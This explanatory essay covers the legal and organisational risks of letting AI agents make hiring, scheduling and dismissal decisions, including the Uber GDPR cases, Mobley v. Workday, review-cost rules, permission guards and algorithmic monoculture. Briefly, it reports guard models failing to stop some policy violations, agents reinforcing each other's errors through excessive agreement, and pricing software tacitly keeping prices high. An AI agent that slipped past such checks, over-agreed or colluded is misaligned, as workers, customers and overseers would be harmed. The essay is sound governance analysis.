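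The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita stresses that Uber's software was not an autonomous AI agent. The software compared a few measurements with thresholds and switched accounts off. The GDPR's ban depends on what a decision does to a person, not on how sophisticated the software is, so it applies to the warehouse firm's agent too. The evidence would be harder to gather, though, because an investigator can read a threshold in a program but would have to reconstruct why a language model picked out the packer.

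### When a human reviewer counts

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm can therefore avoid the article by involving a person in the decision, and the courts have had to decide how much that person must do.

Uber's drivers had already raised this question in Amsterdam, where they sued over earlier dismissals. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Uber told the BBC at the time that it deactivated accounts only after a specialist team had manually reviewed them. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe three judgments that the Amsterdam District Court gave in March 2021, two about Uber and one about its competitor Ola. The court accepted Uber's account of its reviewers and rejected the claim that the dismissals were fully automated. But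 it ordered Ola to explain the logic of one automated decision, the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation.

A month later the same court ordered Uber to restore the accounts of several other drivers within a week. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports that the court treated their dismissals as solely automated under Article 22. The court gave this default judgment without hearing Uber's side, so it is weak evidence of what the reviewers did.

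The appeal court's judgment of April 2023 carries more weight. According to Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, the court examined the facts and found that the human reviews were only symbolic. The court also refused to let Uber withhold relevant information as a trade secret. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied and ordered it to pay the drivers €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance.

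European guidelines, as Kaamel summarises them, likewise require a reviewer to have enough power and knowledge to overturn the system's result, and to look at the data on the worker concerned. A later appeal doesn't make the original decision human, because the worker has already lost their income. The Dutch authority's draft guidance of March 2025 adds that reviewers must actually use their power to overrule the system when a case warrants it.

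The EU's Court of Justice also extended the article in December 2023, in a case about Schufa, a German credit agency whose scores lenders use to decide on loans. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, the agent's ranking of 400 applicants may already be the decision for the 380 whose files no recruiter opens, even though a recruiter formally rejects them.

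### Which rules apply, and from when

Several other laws deal with automated decisions about workers, and some of them have yet to take effect.

| Rule | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Fully automated decisions with serious effects on a person | In force since May 2018 |
| EU AI Act | AI systems for recruiting, managing and dismissing workers | Main duties start in December 2027 |
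| EU Platform Work Directive | People who work through digital platforms | Due in national law by 2 December 2026 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Fully automated decisions, on looser terms than in the EU | Passed in 2025 |
| California civil rights regulations | Discrimination through automated employment decisions | In force since October 2025 |
| California's law on AI-only firing | Dismissals that an AI system decides alone | Signed on 30 September 2026 |

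Under the AI Act, a system is high-risk if its purpose is to select applicants, to decide on promotion or dismissal, or to monitor and evaluate workers. An employer that uses one must appoint competent people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell workers that they are subject to it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027. Until then, an employer that ignores them doesn't breach the Act, but it still has to comply with the GDPR.

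The Platform Work Directive is stricter. Kaamel explains that a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. The platform must give reasons, and if the worker asks for a review, it must in principle reply in writing within two weeks. Uber's drivers would have had a simpler case under this rule because it has no exception for consent or for what a contract requires. The directive does not protect the packer, who works in a warehouse for an ordinary employer.

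The GDPR's rules on automated decisions may become looser. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are lawful. According to PPC Land, the new text would make clear that a company may fully automate a decision even if a person could have made it. The authority's case against Uber would have been different under that wording.

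Britain has already moved in this direction. Mills & Reeve explain that a UK company can now justify an automated decision by its "legitimate interests", a ground that EU law doesn't accept for this purpose, but it must inform the people affected and let them contest the decision, including before a human reviewer. The firm adds that Uber's process would not necessarily have been lawful in Britain.

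California's civil rights regulations make clear that an employer can't avoid a discrimination claim by using an automated system, and they require employers to keep the related records for four years. The state's 2026 law adds a ban on dismissals decided by AI alone. In October 2025, Governor Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill with a similar aim.

### Can a rejected applicant sue the vendor?

The five warehouses that rejected the night-shift team lead all used the same model. Unless she could sue the vendor, she would have to sue all five employers to challenge the same mistake.

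Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and received no offers. In 2023 he filed a US lawsuit against Workday instead of the employers, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it only supplied software and that its customers made the hiring decisions.

In July 2024, federal judge Rita Lin let the main part of *Mobley v. Workday* proceed. US discrimination law covers not only employers but also their agents, meaning those who act on their behalf. She reasoned that if Workday's software rejected applicants as Mobley described, employers had handed it a job they would traditionally do themselves. In May 2025 she let the age claim go forward as a collective action, which other rejected applicants aged 40 or over could join. The group could be very large, since Workday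 had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period concerned.

Both rulings settle only that a vendor whose product screens people out can't have the case thrown out simply because it isn't the employer. They don't decide whether the software discriminated. A vendor of a general agent might still try to distinguish itself from Workday, which built and sold its software for recruitment, by arguing that it no more runs its customers' hiring than the maker of a spreadsheet does. That argument gets weaker as the agent does more work that a spreadsheet can't, such as reading 400 CVs and picking 20.

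In Europe it is harder for a worker to hold the vendor liable. The GDPR puts most duties on the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, which is normally the employer. The Schufa judgment could make a vendor directly answerable if it scores applicants on its own account, but many vendors will argue that they only follow their customers' instructions. From December 2026, new EU product liability rules treat software as a product, but they compensate people for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for losing a job.

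The employer may therefore have to pay for a fault that it can't repair. Reid and colleagues identify who can act on each risk they discuss, and find that for some risks no one currently can. The warehouse firm can stop using a model that misreads job titles, but only the vendor can correct the model. The firm could recover its losses from the vendor if their contract allows it, but a small customer that accepted the vendor's standard terms probably couldn't.

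### The packer's dismissal, approved in a minute

If the firm is in an EU country, the packer's lawyer would first ask for the firm's records, which would show when the manager opened the file and when she approved the letter. She had the authority to stop the dismissal, but the guidelines also require her to examine the data, and she can't have examined the attendance log in a minute, let alone compared it with the rota. The Amsterdam appeal court's reasoning suggests that another court could call her approval symbolic and treat the agent's recommendation as the decision.

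The firm would then need to show that the decision fell under one of the exceptions in Article 22, because it was necessary for the employment contract, authorised by law, or based on the packer's explicit consent. Necessity is hard to argue when a manager could have read the file in half an hour. Consent is also hard to argue, since an employee can't freely refuse his employer's request.

But the law doesn't specify how many minutes make a review meaningful. A minute might be enough if the manager watched a recording of the packer loading stolen goods into his car. If she had spent ten minutes on a file the agent had compiled, she would have satisfied more of the guidelines but still not learned about the bus. A firm could therefore produce good evidence of review without improving its decisions.

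If the court accepts her minute as real review, the packer can no longer rely on Article 22. He can still claim unfair dismissal under national employment law, and the firm would then have to defend its reason and its procedure. That claim may well be stronger, because the firm caused the lateness it dismissed him for. The claim is against the employer, which can't pass it to the agent or the vendor.

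In Britain, by contrast, the firm could have let the agent decide alone if it told the packer and offered him a human review on request. The UK kept stricter rules for sensitive information such as health data, so the firm would be at greater legal risk if the agent had used his doctor's letter. In California, both sides would probably argue over whether an approval given in a minute exempts the dismissal from a ban on AI-only decisions, much as the parties did in the Amsterdam courts over Uber's reviewers.

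None of this makes the manager personally liable for a GDPR fine, since the duties fall on the organisation. She may face consequences inside the firm, especially if its policy names her as the responsible person, but naming her doesn't transfer the firm's liability to her.

### Rules that assume a stated purpose

The AI Act fits the CV-ranking classifier well because its vendor sells it for recruitment. That use makes it high-risk, so the vendor must test and document it for recruitment before selling it. These duties depend on the system's "intended purpose", meaning the use the vendor describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

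A vendor may describe its general agent's purpose as office assistance and exclude personnel decisions in the terms of use, even if many customers ignore this exclusion. Under the Act, whoever changes the purpose of a general system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the vendor's duties. The warehouse firm would then have to run a risk management process, write the technical documentation and certify that the system complies, even though it can't inspect the model and the vendor may replace it next month.

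It is also unclear when the system's purpose changes. The managing director wrote "keep the firm staffed within budget" and never mentioned dismissals. If the agent selects an employee for dismissal while looking for savings, a court might conclude that her instruction gave the system that purpose, or that she only used a general system as its vendor intended. In the second case, the vendor would argue that it hadn't intended the system for dismissals either, and nobody would have done the testing that the Act requires.

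Article 22 is hard to apply to a general system for a different reason. It protects people from a particular decision, but the packer lost his job through an overtime cap, a new shift, a lateness count and a letter, and the manager reviewed only the letter. The new shift caused the harm, but a rota change doesn't usually affect someone as seriously as a dismissal, so the agent could probably make it without human involvement. The AI Act covers task allocation based on workers' behaviour or personal traits, but the agent moved the packer only because the warehouse needed someone at six.

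The duty to explain has the same problem. Uber could have told a driver which rating had triggered his suspension, but an agent's explanation to the packer may not match what produced the recommendation. Better logs would help by at least recording which files the agent opened and in what order.

### Cost and vagueness

Employers object that such rules burden harmless software as well as dangerous software. Newsom gave a similar reason for his 2025 veto, saying the bill would have imposed notice requirements on businesses using even innocuous tools. A rota program that swaps two shifts, for example, makes an automated decision about workers, but few people would think each swap needs legal review.

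Reviewing rejected applicants takes much more time in total than reviewing dismissals. If the warehouse firm dismisses 20 people a year and a manager spends an hour on each, review takes 20 hours a year, which costs little compared with losing a tribunal case. Spending five minutes on each of the 380 applicants who missed the shortlist takes nearly 32 hours for a single vacancy, and the firm bought the agent largely to save that time. The employers' complaint about cost is therefore fairly strong for screening but weak for dismissals.

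The objection that Article 22 is vague is stronger. A firm can't tell from the text whether one minute of human review is enough, or ten, so a careful employer could spend money on a review procedure and still lose in court. In 2025, years after the conduct for which it fined Uber, the Dutch authority was still consulting on what meaningful human intervention requires. The Commission has since proposed to change the article.

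Workers' advocates can reply that a precise minimum for human review would be easy to game. If the law required five minutes, a firm could keep the file open on a manager's screen for that long. Much of the uncertainty is also about borderline cases, whereas in Uber's case the authority found that nobody looked at all. Platforms will need a human decision-maker once EU countries have written the Platform Work Directive into national law, and an employer that can afford an AI agent for payroll can probably also afford to have a manager read dismissal letters.

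Unclear rules also harm workers most, because no one can enforce a right until someone notices an infringement. In a Dutch authority survey published in April 2026, nearly two in five residents did not know they could ask for human intervention in an automated decision. Even with support from a human rights organisation, the French drivers waited six years between their complaint and the fine. They receive none of that money. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation from Uber.

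## What can an organisation do to limit the risks?

The warehouse firm could have avoided the packer's claim by deciding in advance which actions its agent could take alone. Nobody can list every task a general agent will take on, but the firm can sort the actions the agent uses to carry out those tasks, such as sending an email, changing a rota or paying an invoice. For each action, the firm needs to know whether the result can be undone, how much harm an error would do, and whether anyone would notice the error.

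### Sorting actions

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the actions of AI agents into five classes and suggests how much freedom an agent should have in each. The examples below come from the warehouse firm.

| Class | Example | Suggested authority |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Reading the rota | Act alone |
| Restorable | Editing a private draft that has a saved copy | Act, then tell someone |
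| Compensable | Buying stock that the supplier will take back for a fee | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| Hard to recover | Cancelling an employee's door badge | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Emailing salary details to an outsider | Never act alone |

Any action that nobody has classified counts as irreversible. This partly solves the problem of the endless list, because the system asks about an unforeseen action before it can cause an accident. Classifying actions still takes judgement. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the pair's draft labels with an AI's help, he agreed with 75 and rated 67 of the others as harder to undo than the draft had.

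An undo command can also erase work that people did after the agent's change. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file and a person then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed both changes. Similarly, if the firm restored Monday's rota on Wednesday, it would lose any swaps the packers had agreed on Tuesday.

Irreversible actions vary in how much harm they do. Under these definitions, any message deliberately sent to an outsider is irreversible, so a thank-you note to a supplier falls in the same class as the leaked salaries. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) therefore also considers how severe an error would be and whether anything independent of the model can check the result. It ranks reversibility first, because an error does less damage if someone can undo it. But someone has to notice the error first. The firm could still invite the night-shift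 team lead to an interview, but it won't, because nobody there knows that the agent misread her job title.

The table applies all three questions to four of the agent's actions.

| Action | Can the firm undo it? | Harm from an error | Would anyone notice? | Sensible authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a rota | Yes, until the shifts start | Usually small | Gaps, yes; an unreachable shift, only if the worker complains | Agent drafts, and staff can object before it takes effect |
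| Ordering stock | Usually, for a fee | Small, with a spending limit | Yes, at delivery | Agent orders within the limit |
| Rejecting an applicant | Only until someone else takes the job | Small for the firm, large for the applicant | Rarely | Agent ranks, and a recruiter reads the shortlist and a sample of the rest |
| Dismissing a worker | Only partly, since a worker who returns has still gone without pay | Severe | The worker would, but the firm may never learn that its reason was wrong | Agent gathers records, and a person decides |

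The packer's trouble began with a rota change in the first row that looked harmless. If the firm only sorts actions one by one, it misses harm that builds up across several of them. It should therefore add a condition, for example that a worker must confirm any new starting time.

### When is a review worth its cost?

A simple rule can help the firm decide which actions a person should check. Review a decision when

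p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the decision is wrong, d is the chance that a review catches the error, L is the loss the error would cause, and c is the cost of the review. Suppose that the agent is wrong 5% of the time and reviewers catch half of its errors.

- For a dismissal with L = $50,000 and c = $200, the expected saving is 0.05 × 0.5 × $50,000 = $1,250, so the firm should review it.
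- For a stock order with L = $100 and c = $10, the expected saving is 0.05 × 0.5 × $100 = $2.50, so it should not.

The firm can use the same numbers to set a spending limit for the agent. Reviewing an order is worth the money once the possible loss exceeds $10 / (0.05 × 0.5) = $400, so the agent could place smaller orders without review. Reviewing a dismissal would cover its cost even if the review caught only 8% of errors.

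The rule doesn't account for reviewers sometimes overturning correct decisions. If the manager blocked one justified dismissal in ten, at a cost of $5,000 each, the firm would lose an average of 0.95 × 0.1 × $5,000 = $475 per case. The net saving would fall to $775, still well above the $200 cost of the review.

The firm will have to guess most of these numbers. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) shows with a mathematical model that small changes in a worker's or an AI's ability can abruptly change whether it is best to keep a task, delegate it with checks or delegate it without them. A bad guess won't change the best choice for dismissals, but it could for a $400 order.

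### What the rule leaves out

Whether a recruiter should read the applications an AI system rejects depends heavily on whose losses the firm counts. If each reading takes five minutes of the recruiter's time, at a cost of $3, and one reading in 40 corrects a wrong rejection, then reading pays only when a wrong rejection costs more than $120. With 400 applicants for one post, the firm's own loss is probably smaller than that, because it will hire someone nearly as good. A firm that counts only its own losses will therefore leave the rejections unread, even though a wrongly rejected applicant may lose a year of better wages.

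Applying the rule to dismissals would also give less protection to workers who are cheaper to dismiss. If wrongly dismissing a temporary worker would cost the firm $5,000, the expected saving from a review is $125, so the firm would skip the review, which costs $200. But a worker's right to a fair procedure doesn't depend on how much a review saves the firm. The firm should therefore use the rule only where neither the law nor its own duties require a review.

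The rule also treats p as fixed, although errors cluster. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) analysed records of coding agents and of agents working through a benchmark. In both sets, a statistical model that took account of an agent's earlier errors predicted later ones better than a model that didn't. The analysis is exploratory and doesn't show that earlier errors cause later ones. Still, a firm should check more after it finds a mistake. If the chance of a wrong order rises from 5% to 50% after a first one, the expected saving from reviewing the $100 order is $25, which makes the review worthwhile.

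Unreviewed errors can also spread, for example when the agent bases next month's orders on a wrong stock count. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds this to the calculation. If a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, h is the expected harm from one of them and β is how strongly errors spread, the average cost per action is

(1 − a)c + ah(1 + βa)

This assumes that review catches every error. If errors don't spread (β = 0), the cheapest policy is to review everything when h exceeds c and nothing when it doesn't. If errors do spread and h is below c, the cheapest policy leaves a share (c − h) / (2βh) of actions unreviewed, provided this is less than 1. In the paper's example, h is a third of c and this share is 0.78, so the firm should still review about a fifth of these low-risk actions.

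Comparing the expected saving from review with its cost is unreliable for rare disasters. Suppose an agent has a one in 100,000 chance of wiping the staff records each time it updates them, and the loss would be $2 million. If review costs $10 per update and would prevent half of these losses, its expected saving equals its cost. Review is worthwhile if the true chance is ten times higher but not if it is ten times lower, and several thousand uneventful updates wouldn't tell the firm which is right. Expected value is also a poor guide for a company that one such loss would bankrupt. Removing the agent's ability to delete records is a better remedy.

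*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule under which the agent refers a decision to a person whenever its confidence is low, the action is irreversible or the cost exceeds a set budget. The firm doesn't have to estimate the chance of disaster to use this rule, but it would have to approve all 380 rejection emails.

### Limits outside the model

Narrow permissions are the most direct safeguard. For example, an agent might be able to read payroll but not change it, so a misread instruction can't stop anyone's pay. It might also book interviews from an address that can't send offers. Reid and colleagues add that when one agent passes work to another, the second should receive only the permissions its part of the task needs. However, someone has to set the permissions and keep changing them, and the agent will get stuck on tasks it could have finished with broader permissions.

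An organisation can deal with forgotten instructions, like the one that Meta's Summer Yue gave her email agent, by keeping rules outside the model's memory. A fixed program between the agent and its tools checks every action against the written rules. For example, it blocks any rejection email that the recruiter has not approved. Someone has to translate the firm's policy into conditions that a program can test, which is easy for "no order above $400" but close to impossible for "treat applicants fairly".

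Several experiments support this measure. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) found that including the policy in an agent's instructions greatly reduced violations, but many remained. When other AI models were used as guards, between 10% and 17% of attempted violations still succeeded, and about 8% got past a guard that the researchers had trained for the task.

Fixed checks did better in narrower tests. In *SOCpilot* (2026), which concerns AI advice on responding to cyberattacks, violations fell almost to zero and the system still covered its tasks. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports better compliance in simulated customer service, with no loss of task success. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) found that a fixed check stopped every forbidden payment in a simulated bank, though his company develops the check.

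A fixed check stops only the violations that someone remembered to write into it. In a retail test in *NOMOS* (2026), 21 of the 40 violations that got through involved two clauses missing from the program, one on where refunds go and one on exchanges for the same item. A simple rule that the customer must confirm first accounted for 84% of the 208 actions blocked in the same test. A firm could therefore get much of the benefit by starting with a few confirmation rules.

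None of these experiments took place in a personnel department or measured harm to real people. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) comes closer to real harm by surveying 52 publicly reported AI incidents. It concludes that permission limits, filters, monitoring and similar controls would have fully prevented 40 of them. That figure probably overstates what a firm would achieve, because the right control is much easier to identify after an accident than before one.

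### Who approves, and how often

An organisation can separate the proposer from the approver, so that the agent that drafts a dismissal can't also carry it out. A mistake then harms someone only if the person approving the dismissal also misses it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewers who see only finished outputs miss errors. The approver should therefore also see how the agent arrived at its proposal.

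Approving actions takes people a lot of time. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see when their software would have asked for permission. It would have asked 1,904 times in 1,209 ordinary runs, and only 119 of the 770 ordinary runs that had succeeded would have finished without a prompt. It would also have paused the harmful action in all 29 attacks that they could trace to one action, while a simpler rule, which asks before any change, would have paused 18 of them. A replay can't show whether people would have refused those actions, and Waghmare and Sufi don't claim that their method reduces harm in practice.

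*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) notes the danger of people approving by reflex. To prevent this, Reid and colleagues suggest capping the number of reviews per person and pausing low-priority agents when the queue grows too long. They also recommend planting known errors among the real cases and counting how many the reviewers catch, which would give the firm its own figure for d to replace the assumed 0.5.

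Managers can also approve a rule once instead of every action, as *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes. For example, the managing director might let the AI agent spend up to $2,000 a week on agency shifts. The agent would book shifts within that limit without asking, ask about borderline cases, and leave anything beyond the limit to a person.

### Trial periods, logs and owners

An organisation can give an agent a trial period. At first, the agent only makes proposals, alongside the people who do the work. If its proposals closely match their choices, it places small orders, then larger ones. Reid and colleagues recommended this kind of staged exposure in 2025. It limits the damage from unforeseen weaknesses, but the firm pays for the work twice during the trial.

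A trial can show that an agent is reliable only for actions the firm takes often. An agent that is wrong one time in ten still has about a 12% chance of getting 20 dismissals in a row right. To show with 95% confidence that the agent errs less than 1% of the time, the firm would need about 300 cases without an error. At 20 dismissals a year, that takes 15 years, and the vendor will have replaced the model long before then. The firm can therefore use a trial to justify widening the agent's authority over stock, but not over dismissals.

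Logs help the firm find an error after it has happened and stop the next one. Reid and colleagues recommend recording what each agent did, what it passed on and how it interpreted what it received. With such a log, the warehouse manager could have traced the packer's late arrivals to the new shift. Logs need storage and, more importantly, someone with time to read them. They also create another copy of sensitive staff records that the firm has to protect.

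Every agent also needs an owner. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a register that gives each agent a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose needs, and an expiry date after which it stops unless someone renews it. With such a register, a firm could catch an agent that was given payroll access for the Christmas bonuses and still has it in March. The paper cites a survey in which 82% of organisations had found agents running that nobody had approved, but a vendor of control software commissioned the survey, so the number is only a rough guide. A register takes little effort to keep, but the owner needs the power to switch the agent off. Otherwise, the owner can be blamed for what the agent does without being able to stop it.

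### The people affected and the people who do the work

Telling people about a decision and letting them appeal can catch errors that only they can see. The firm tells applicants and staff that an AI agent took part, which information it used, and how to reach someone who can change the result. The packer could then have explained about the bus before he lost his job.

Handling appeals can take less time than reviewing every rejection. If 5% of the 380 rejected applicants appeal and each appeal takes 20 minutes, the recruiter spends just over six hours on them, compared with nearly 32 hours for a five-minute look at every file. But the people who appeal will be confident and well informed, and the team lead may not appeal because she assumes the firm found someone better. Reviewing a random sample of rejections would reach people like her.

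Staff also need to remain able to do the work themselves. Reid and colleagues suggest reserving a share of decisions for people, which keeps them practised and engaged. The recruiter might handle every tenth vacancy without the agent, losing a tenth of the time it saves him. The firm could then carry on when the agent is offline, unlike Andon Market, whose employee couldn't sell a mug without its agent. It could also compare the agent's choices with the recruiter's, and without that comparison it could only guess at p.

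The experiments on fixed checks didn't test owners, appeals or reserved decisions. Reid and colleagues present their controls as recommendations and don't measure how much harm each one prevents.

### What large companies report

*Unmitigated?* gives some idea of how many companies discuss these risks in public. The study uses 539 annual reports, policies and other public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. A language model searched the relevant passages for 24 risks from the AI risk repository, and people then checked the result for every company and risk.

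Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. Among the largest 1,000, an estimated 62% acknowledged none, with a margin of about eight points either way. Discrimination was the risk that the top 100 mentioned most, at 41%. Only 6% mentioned overreliance, and 1% mentioned risks from several agents interacting. Four companies, all in the information sector, mentioned loss of human agency, which includes delegating key decisions to AI.

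The study doesn't show which risks the companies reduce. Of the top 100 companies, 71 reported taking some measure, but they rarely linked a measure to a particular risk. At least three reported a measure without acknowledging any risk.

Public documents don't reliably show what companies do, because a company may manage a risk without publishing anything about it, or publish a policy that nobody follows. The researchers invited companies to correct the record, and 16 of the 173 they reached replied. The documents date from early 2026 or before, so they may not reflect recent changes.

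The researchers want companies to state which risks they face and which measures address them. They point to climate reporting, where listed companies in the UK cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the government made them publish the figures. Hiring errors would be harder to report than emissions, because most companies would first have to find out how many applicants they had wrongly rejected.

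## Could delegation across many organisations cause large-scale harm?

Even a company that counted the applicants it had wrongly rejected wouldn't know whether its competitors had rejected the same people. An applicant can usually recover from one wrong rejection, but being wrongly rejected by every employer in an area can end a career. Delegation could also cause large-scale harm if different organisations' AI agents triggered failures in one another, or if people gradually lost the ability to overrule the systems that do their work.

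### One mistake at ten employers

Suppose a qualified supervisor applies to ten warehouses, and each has a one in two chance of wrongly rejecting her. If the ten employers judge her independently, the chance that all of them reject her is

(1/2)^10 = 1/1,024

or about once in 1,000. If they all use one model that always gives the same answer, they all reject her half the time. She can expect five invitations on average in both cases, so no single employer's records would show a difference.

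This is the danger of algorithmic monoculture, in which many organisations make decisions using the same model or closely related ones, and so make the same errors. The table shows how the risk falls if the ten employers use several models whose errors are independent.

| Number of models in use | Chance that all ten employers reject her |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 3.1% |
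| 10 | 0.1% |

The example exaggerates the contrast. Employers who rent the same model give it different adverts and instructions, and a language model may answer the same request differently on different days. Human recruiters aren't fully independent either, since many distrust gaps in a CV. Even so, if the ten decisions are identical for one applicant in five and independent for the rest, the chance of ten rejections is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8/1,024, or about 10%. That is roughly a hundred times the chance if all the decisions were independent.

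Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that an arbitrary rejection by one employer may not wrong anyone, but that arbitrary rejection across a whole job market wrongs the applicant because it shuts them out of an important part of life.

### A better model can lead to worse hires

Employers might lose too. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) analyses two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm ranks applicants using either its own recruiters, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or a shared algorithm that is more accurate than the recruiters. The paper proves that each firm can be better off using the algorithm whatever the other firm does, yet both can end up with worse hires than if neither had used it.

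In a small example, three applicants are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. Each pair of applicants in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's likelihood by 0.5 for recruiters and by 0.46 for the algorithm, so the correct ranking is the most likely one. The recruiters put the best applicant first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table gives the average value of one firm's hire.

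| | Other firm uses recruiters | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses recruiters | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

The algorithm gives the better result in both columns, so both firms adopt it. They then get 1.236 each, slightly less than the 1.241 they had before. When the algorithm wrongly puts the best applicant last, both firms pass her over, whereas a second set of recruiters might have noticed her. The chance that neither firm hires her rises from 11.6% to 12.7%.

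The loss in this example is only about 0.5%, and it disappears once the algorithm ranks the best applicant first about 61% of the time. Employers therefore have little reason to worry about monoculture if the shared model is clearly better than their recruiters. An applicant the model misjudges has more reason to worry, because its accuracy on other people doesn't help her.

Monoculture also benefits some applicants. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) extended the analysis to large markets and found that a shared algorithm tends to select worse applicants overall, but that more applicants get the job they most wanted. Someone the algorithm rates highly receives offers from all the employers using it and can choose among them.

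### Different models, similar errors

Using several vendors helps less if their models make the same mistakes. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) found that training separate models on the same data made them fail the same individuals more often. Building different systems on one shared base model had mixed effects.

In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Toups, Bommasani and colleagues examined commercial systems for recognising images, speech and text. Every vendor's system failed on some of the same inputs, and this happened more often than it would if their errors were independent. When a vendor improved its system, it rarely did better on the inputs that every other system also got wrong.

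Different language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one widely used set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers. Larger and more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but concentrate them on the same people.

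Reid and colleagues explain the overlap in their 2025 report on agents within one organisation. Models from different companies process text in similar ways, learn partly from the same web pages, and go through similar training on human feedback. The hiring tests already described fit this explanation. Seven models all recommended the shop applicant whom nobody would vouch for, and CVs that expressed doubt about AI lost to every alternative.

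None of these studies followed real people from one employer to the next, so they don't show how many workers have been kept out of a job by shared errors. To find out, researchers would need matched records from competing employers, who have little reason to provide them.

### When agents pass errors to one another

Several employers can make the same mistake even if their systems have no contact. If their agents exchange messages, a mistake can also spread from one organisation to another. Reid and colleagues warn that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each agent is safe on its own, giving the example of a manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads a sales chart.

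1. The forecasting agent reads "10.5K units" as 105,000 units.
2. The purchasing agent orders materials for 105,000 units and pays extra for fast delivery.
3. The planning agent moves workers from other products and books overtime.
4. The logistics agent reserves lorries and warehouse space in three states.

Each agent treats the previous agent's output as a fact. A human buyer would probably have queried a tenfold increase.

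Agents can also misunderstand each other without making a factual error. In another of the report's examples, an agent managing an electricity grid tells a public relations agent that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger but still fragile. The public relations agent announces that power is back to normal, thousands of households switch on their appliances, and the substation fails again.

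Agents may also reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them. Reid and colleagues attribute this partly to language models' tendency to agree too readily.

These examples are invented, and they all concern agents that one organisation controls. The manufacturer could at least stop all four agents and compare their logs. If the purchasing agent belonged to a supplier and the logistics agent to a haulage company, no one would have the authority to do either. The companies might also have signed contracts with each other by the time someone noticed the problem.

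How far such an error travels depends on how often agents check what they receive. Suppose a recruitment agency's agent wrongly records that a packer was dismissed for theft, and sends the record to three employers' agents. Each accepts it unchecked with probability a and, if it does, sends it to three more. One wrong record then produces R = 3a further wrong records on average. If R is below 1, the average total is

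1 / (1 − R)

With a = 20%, R is 0.6 and the error reaches 2.5 places on average. With a = 30%, R is 0.9 and the average rises to ten. With a = 40%, R is 1.2 and the error can keep spreading until there are no new employers left to reach. A small decline in checking at each firm could therefore allow a local error to affect the packer across the industry.

### Invented markets and real ones

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* examines how AI agents interact in two constructed scenarios. In an electricity market, trading agents copy each other and make prices swing, keep prices high without agreeing to, produce chaotic price movements, or develop their own ways of communicating. In a social welfare system, agents' interactions lead to an implicit form of social scoring. The scenarios are based on published research, but they illustrate possible outcomes without estimating how likely they are.

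Some of these patterns have occurred with simpler software. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon used programs that each set the price of a biology textbook based on the other's price. One charged 0.9983 times the other's price, and the other charged 1.270589 times the first's. Each round multiplied the price by about 1.27, and it doubled roughly every three days, passing $23 million before a person intervened. Both programs followed their owners' instructions. Nobody bought the book, so the harm was negligible.

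The US stock market crash of 6 May 2010 was more serious. A fund manager's program sold futures contracts at a pace that depended on trading volume but not on price. Other firms' programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. Share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Regulators later introduced automatic trading pauses for individual shares. Few job markets have an authority that could impose such a pause.

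Some real-world evidence also suggests that software can keep prices high without an agreement. Assad, Clark and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), studied German petrol stations and inferred from price movements which ones had adopted pricing software. In markets with just two stations, profit margins rose only if both had adopted it. Software could keep wages low in the same way. If five warehouses' agents monitor each other's job adverts and match any pay rise within the hour, none gains applicants by offering more, and all five may learn to keep pay low. A court would struggle to find an agreement, because the agents never exchanged a message.

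There is less evidence for general agents. In the AI Village experiment, agents from several companies spent days looking for a list that one of them had invented. The error did spread between agents, but it did little harm. Reid and colleagues also cite work by Estornell and Liu, who found that debates among similar models can settle on the majority view without correcting it.

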